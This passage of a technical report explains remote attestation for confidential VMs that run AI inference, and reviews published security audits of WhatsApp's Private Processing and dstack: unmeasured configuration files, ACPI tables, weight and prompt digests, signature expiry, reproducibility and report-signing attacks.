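The simplest remedy, as for RTMR3, is a fixed image in which only one program has access. This suits a dedicated AI server but is harder to arrange when many containers share a guest.

For a shared guest, the operator can add a small certifying program that starts early in the boot:

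1. The boot software measures the certifying program and its public key.
2. The certifying program checks the digest of the reporting program and signs that program's public key.
3. The reporting program collects the nonce, both public keys, the certificate, the IMA log and the register values, and signs them.
4. It puts a hash of the whole collection in the report data.

The verifier recomputes the hash and follows the signatures from the measured public key to the reporting program. The monitoring tool can still request a report, but it can't produce a valid certificate for its own key. But an attacker who controls the kernel can read the private keys from memory. On SEV-SNP, the operator can move the certifying program into the SVSM, whose memory the kernel can't read.

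### Guessing a short prompt from its hash

An outsider may be able to guess a user's request from its hash, just as with a system prompt in a PCR. Suppose a hospital asks, "Does patient 48213 have HIV?" and an outsider later obtains the receipt, which contains the request's hash. If the outsider knows the hospital's usual wording and that patient numbers have five digits, there are only 100,000 possible questions, and a laptop can hash them all in less than a second. The response is even easier to guess from its hash if it is just "yes" or "no".

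Hashes of private values hide the original text only when it is too unpredictable to guess, although the TME paper states that they reveal nothing about it. The paper's hash tree uses salts, which are random values that the software adds before hashing. Without a salt, Carol could hash likely questions and answers and compare the results with Dan's digest.

The agent server could compute

request hash = SHA-256(salt || prompt)

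with a new 32-byte random salt for each request. The outsider would then have to guess the salt as well, which is impossible in practice. Identical questions would also get different hashes, so nobody could tell from the receipts that a customer had asked the same thing twice.

Tsyrulnikov points out that, with this protection, someone who has only the prompt can no longer check the receipt, so the customer has to keep the salt and give it to any auditor. The draft suggests the receipt's nonce as one possible salt. That is a poor choice if outsiders may see the receipt, because the receipt contains the nonce in readable form. A separate random value that the server sends over the encrypted connection is safer.

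## What security audits found outside the measurements

A correct launch digest proves little if the guest then reads a file that nobody measured. Auditors found such files in two deployed systems, WhatsApp's message summaries and dstack. They also found measurements that no program compared with anything.

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so its owner, Meta, normally can't read them. An optional feature, Private Processing, sends messages to an AI model for summarising, and Meta designed it so that its engineers couldn't read them there either. The phone connects to a confidential VM on AMD SEV-SNP. That VM passes the messages to a second one, which writes the summary, and a third, which checks it against Meta's standards. The phone verifies the first VM's attestation report, and the first VM verifies the others. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, signs the digest of each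 approved image, and the phone refuses any VM whose launch digest lacks a signature.

Meta commissioned two reviews before launch. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) describes one, in which six consultants from the security firm Trail of Bits spent 12 engineer-weeks on the system between 3 and 28 February 2025. They had the source code and running machines, and assumed that the attacker might be a Meta employee with physical access. They reported 28 issues, eight of high severity. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 and partly fixed four. The eight it left open were all low severity or informational. In April 2026 the firm published lessons for other developers in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*.

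*Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes the other review, by NCC Group. NCC Group spent 115 person-days on it in the first half of 2025, mostly reading source code. It reported 21 findings, and Meta fixed 16 of them.

### Inputs that the launch digest missed

Meta's launch digest covered the firmware, kernel, initial file system and command line, and dm-verity protected the system disk. Neither covered the separate disk of settings and certificates that the host gave each guest.

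One unmeasured file set environment variables for a service that ran with root privileges. Some environment variables make Linux load extra code into a program as it starts, so anyone who could edit this file could run their own code in the guest without changing the attestation report. On the agent server, such code could copy every request or replace the system prompt in memory, and the digests of the weights would still be correct.

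Meta fixed this by restricting the file instead of measuring it. The guest now accepts only a fixed list of variable names, with values of at most 50 characters containing only letters, digits, dots, underscores and dashes. Bakos Lang and colleagues explain that the file describes Meta's internal network, which can change quickly, so it can't easily be included in the attestation. The restriction works well for addresses and port numbers, but it wouldn't work for a system prompt because harmful instructions can be written in ordinary English. An operator therefore has to measure prompts.

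Hess and colleagues rated this file high severity because of the code it could load. NCC Group rated it low risk and described it mainly as a way to change network settings unnoticed.

**ACPI tables** were another gap. The hypervisor supplies these tables, which describe the machine's hardware to the operating system. They can also contain small programs that the guest's kernel runs during boot, with access to the guest's memory. The tables weren't part of the initial memory that AMD's secure processor hashes, so the launch digest was the same whatever they contained.

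Meta switched to a custom bootloader based on Stage0, from the open-source Project Oak. The launch digest now includes the expected digest of the ACPI table, and the bootloader checks the table against that expected digest. The host can't alter the expected digest without changing the launch digest, as with a dm-verity root hash on the kernel command line.

The host can also attach devices. NCC Group found that the guest automatically started any network card the hypervisor added, which could have let private data leak. Meta added rules that block these cards. Trail of Bits found that the guests didn't verify the GPUs' own attestation reports. The guests now run NVIDIA's verification tool before the main service starts. Meta still planned to add revocation checks.

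### Weights and prompts with signed digests

Meta took digests of its model weights and system prompts, and Cloudflare signed them. The auditors found problems with what those digests covered and with what happened when a check failed.

Meta originally stored the weights as pickle files, a Python format that can contain code that runs when a program loads the file. A digest can show that the server loaded the same file as before, but not that the file contains only numbers. Meta shows the weights only to reviewers who sign a non-disclosure agreement, and Hess and colleagues add that even those reviewers might miss code hidden in a model file. Meta has since moved to the vLLM inference server, which doesn't load pickle files, and to the safetensors format, which doesn't run code.

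The guest was supposed to check weights and prompts against their signed digests at start-up. When Trail of Bits altered one of these files in February 2025, the checking service reported an error and failed, but the main service started anyway. Bakos Lang and colleagues write that the system would catch altered weights at boot, but it didn't in this test. The main service's configuration said that the check should run first, but didn't require it to succeed. Meta added that requirement, and a later test confirmed that the main service no longer starts after a failed check.

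Another problem remained open. Each set of weights or prompts is a directory, and Meta hashes the files one by one, puts their digests in order of file name, and hashes the result. For a directory with two files,

directory digest = SHA-256(SHA-256(file 1) || SHA-256(file 2))

The file names determine the order in which the files are hashed, but the names themselves aren't hashed. Suppose a directory contains one prompt for long conversations and another for short ones. Somebody could rename the files so that the guest used the short-conversation prompt for long conversations and ignored the other file. The digest wouldn't change as long as the files stayed in the same order. An event log that doesn't hash names has the same weakness.

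Meta replied that these files can't run code in the guest, and that its internal controls make such a change harder. That is a fair answer to the risk of stolen messages, but a prompt changes what a model does without running any code. Hess and colleagues recommend packing the directory into an archive that keeps the file names and hashing the archive, which takes little work. They also suggest including the archive's purpose in the digest, so that the guest can refuse to load a file for any other use.

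### What Cloudflare's signature proved

The public can inspect the VM and container images after accepting some terms. For models and prompts, the public gets only digests and signatures.

Meta's documents called the signed statements "inclusion proofs", a term that normally means proof that a digest is in an append-only log, usually built as a hash tree. Bakos Lang and colleagues found that Meta's system didn't appear to use such a log, and that Cloudflare signed the digests and published them on a server. Cloudflare could therefore sign a digest without publishing it and the phone would still accept it, whereas a real inclusion proof would require the digest to be in the log.

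Hess and colleagues describe a public append-only ledger but list reliance on one honest party as an unresolved issue. By both reviews' accounts, the user therefore still has to trust Cloudflare. Meta said future versions would replace this trust with cryptographic verification.

NCC Group was less convinced by published digests of secret files. Its reviewers read the system prompts and judged them suitable, but users have to trust that judgment. They recommended a fixed procedure for repeat reviews and more openness about how models and prompts get into the guest. They also suggested depositing copies of the secret files with a third party, so that Meta could later prove what had run. Such a deposit would suit the agent server if its weights were secret, because a customer with a complaint could have an expert examine the exact model behind a digest.

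The phones also accepted signatures from any of Meta's logs, including test logs that nobody monitored. They now accept signatures only from logs on a trusted list.

### Old reports and old images

WhatsApp's report data originally contained a digest of the server's public key but no nonce. The report correctly identified the image and the key, but nothing tied it to the current connection, so an attacker who extracted the private key once could use it with the same report on any machine indefinitely. Meta now includes a random value from the phone's TLS handshake in every report, and the phone checks it. For new designs, Trail of Bits recommends a value derived from the record of the whole handshake.

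A newly generated report can describe an outdated image. Cloudflare's signatures originally never expired, so someone could have kept running an old image with a known security hole. When NCC Group checked the fix in April 2025, signatures were valid for 90 days. Hess and colleagues give a validity period of three weeks for VM images.

Checking an expiry date requires a reliable clock, but the host controls the guest's clock. When one of Meta's VMs checks another's signature, it uses its own time or the time in the phone's request, whichever is later, so a host can't make an expired signature look valid by setting the clock back.

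### Images that outsiders could not rebuild

Meta planned to publish its VM images, and the launch digest identified each one exactly. But outsiders couldn't rebuild the images from source code, so they couldn't connect an image to code that people could read. Changing a single instruction in one compiled program could be enough to add a back door.

Someone had compiled the boot firmware by hand, and the deployment process fetched it from internal storage. A single engineer could have changed the firmware without a colleague noticing, and Cloudflare would have signed the resulting digest like any other. Hess and colleagues rated this high severity, partly because it also weakened Meta's own controls.

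Meta now builds its programs automatically from recorded source code or checks them against recorded digests. This helps Meta's staff more than outsiders, who can't reproduce the full image. In April 2026, Trail of Bits still described full reproducibility as a challenge.

### dstack's measurements and who checks them

Outsiders have an easier time with dstack. Its developers designed the guest image to be reproducible, and a separate tool computes the expected register values on a machine without TDX. The two consultants behind zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) found other weaknesses. These are the ones that bear most on measurement:

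| Finding | Severity | What was missing | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boot firmware trusted the host | High | The launch digest was accurate, but the firmware wasn't built to resist a hostile host | Switched to a build that distrusts the host |
| Configuration files could name container images by a changeable label | Medium | `compose-hash` covered the label but not the image | Agreed to require image digests in production, through documentation |
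| The host could replace encrypted environment values | Medium | Encryption hid the values but didn't show who wrote them | Documentation, with authentication planned |
| The default key server ignored `compose-hash` | Medium | RTMR3 included the digest, but the key server didn't check it | Documentation |
| Two configuration files were outside RTMR3 | Low | No register covered their contents | Documentation on why measuring them was unnecessary |
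| The verification library ignored revoked certificates | Low | A quote from a processor with a revoked certificate could pass | Added the check |

dstack's developers answered four of these six findings mainly with documentation, so whoever deploys an application has to close those gaps. How much they matter depends on the application. An unmeasured configuration file may deserve its low rating if it contains a display setting, but not if it contains the agent server's system prompt.

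The default key server belonged to a test setup. Unless its settings were changed, it returned the same keys whatever configuration the guest reported, which shows that recording a digest isn't enough.

### Cloud machines and measurements nobody can reproduce

Eisoldt and colleagues sort the parts of a cloud provider's confidential VM into three classes, and the audited systems fit the same scheme:

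| Class | Example from the survey | Example from the audits |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured | The guest operating system on Amazon's SEV-SNP machines | WhatsApp's ACPI tables before the repair |
| Measured and reproducible | Amazon's guest firmware | dstack's guest image |
| Measured but impossible to reproduce | Microsoft Azure's guest firmware and the layer above it | WhatsApp's VM images |

On Amazon's machines in early 2025, customers could rebuild the open-source firmware and check its launch digest. The launch digest didn't cover the operating system, and Amazon's closed-source tool modified the customer's disk image before launch. An agent server on these machines could put a digest of its weights in the attestation report's data field, but a customer couldn't tell from the report which operating system and loader had supplied that digest.

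Azure placed a closed-source layer between the guest's operating system and the hardware. This layer included the vTPM, so a customer who recorded weights in a PCR had to trust Microsoft's code to maintain the PCR correctly. The layer also fetched the hardware report at start-up and stored it, so a customer couldn't add a nonce to that report. Microsoft was developing an open-source replacement at the time.

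A launch digest for closed-source software, like a digest of secret weights, shows only that the software hasn't changed or that it matches a value the provider published.

dstack's default key server doesn't fit any of the three classes. Its guests' configuration was both measured and reproducible, and the failure was in the comparison.

### Attacks on the signing of reports

All of these checks assume that only a genuine, uncompromised processor can sign a report. Researchers have shown that this assumption can fail by exploiting firmware flaws and by tampering with the hardware. AMD patches firmware flaws and derives each chip's signing key partly from the firmware version, so old firmware can't sign with a newer version's key. Physical tampering is harder to fix, so in June 2026 customers still had to trust whoever had custody of the machine, as Asad and colleagues noted.

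Phones running WhatsApp initially read the firmware version from the attestation report, where compromised firmware could write any number. They now check the version against AMD's certificate for the signing key. At first they also accepted reports from any AMD chip, so an attacker could have used a key from a chip that Meta had never owned. AMD's certificates last seven years, and Bakos Lang and colleagues point out that AMD's revocation lists don't cover individual chips. Meta now publishes digests of the certificates for the chips it uses. Hess and colleagues consider this a partial fix because outsiders still can't check the integrity of those chips. Intel revokes certificates for individual processors, and in June 2025 zkSecurity found several on Intel's revocation list with "key compromise" as the reason.

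### What the audits suggest about other systems

Trail of Bits expects other deployments to repeat the flaws it found at WhatsApp, and the dstack audit partly supports this. dstack comes from a different company and runs on a different processor, but it had the same kinds of flaws. Its host could change environment values, some of its configuration was unmeasured, and one of its digests didn't block anything when it was wrong. An auditor of another system should look for these problems first.

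The audits can't show how common such flaws are. Both companies chose to pay for a review and allowed its publication, and companies that do neither may have worse systems. Published audits also don't list every flaw. Only about seven of NCC Group's 21 findings closely match one of Trail of Bits' 28, although both firms examined the same service in the same months. Each firm may have left out problems the other had already reported to Meta, but some of the difference probably comes from what each team happened to notice.

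Other operators can reuse the auditors' method more safely than their results. The agent server's operator would list everything the guest receives from the host, including weights, prompts, environment variables and hardware tables. Each item needs either a measurement that covers it or a rule that makes it harmless. The operator would then alter the items one at a time and confirm that the guest refuses to start or the customer's software refuses to connect. Trail of Bits says this kind of test could have caught many of the problems at WhatsApp.
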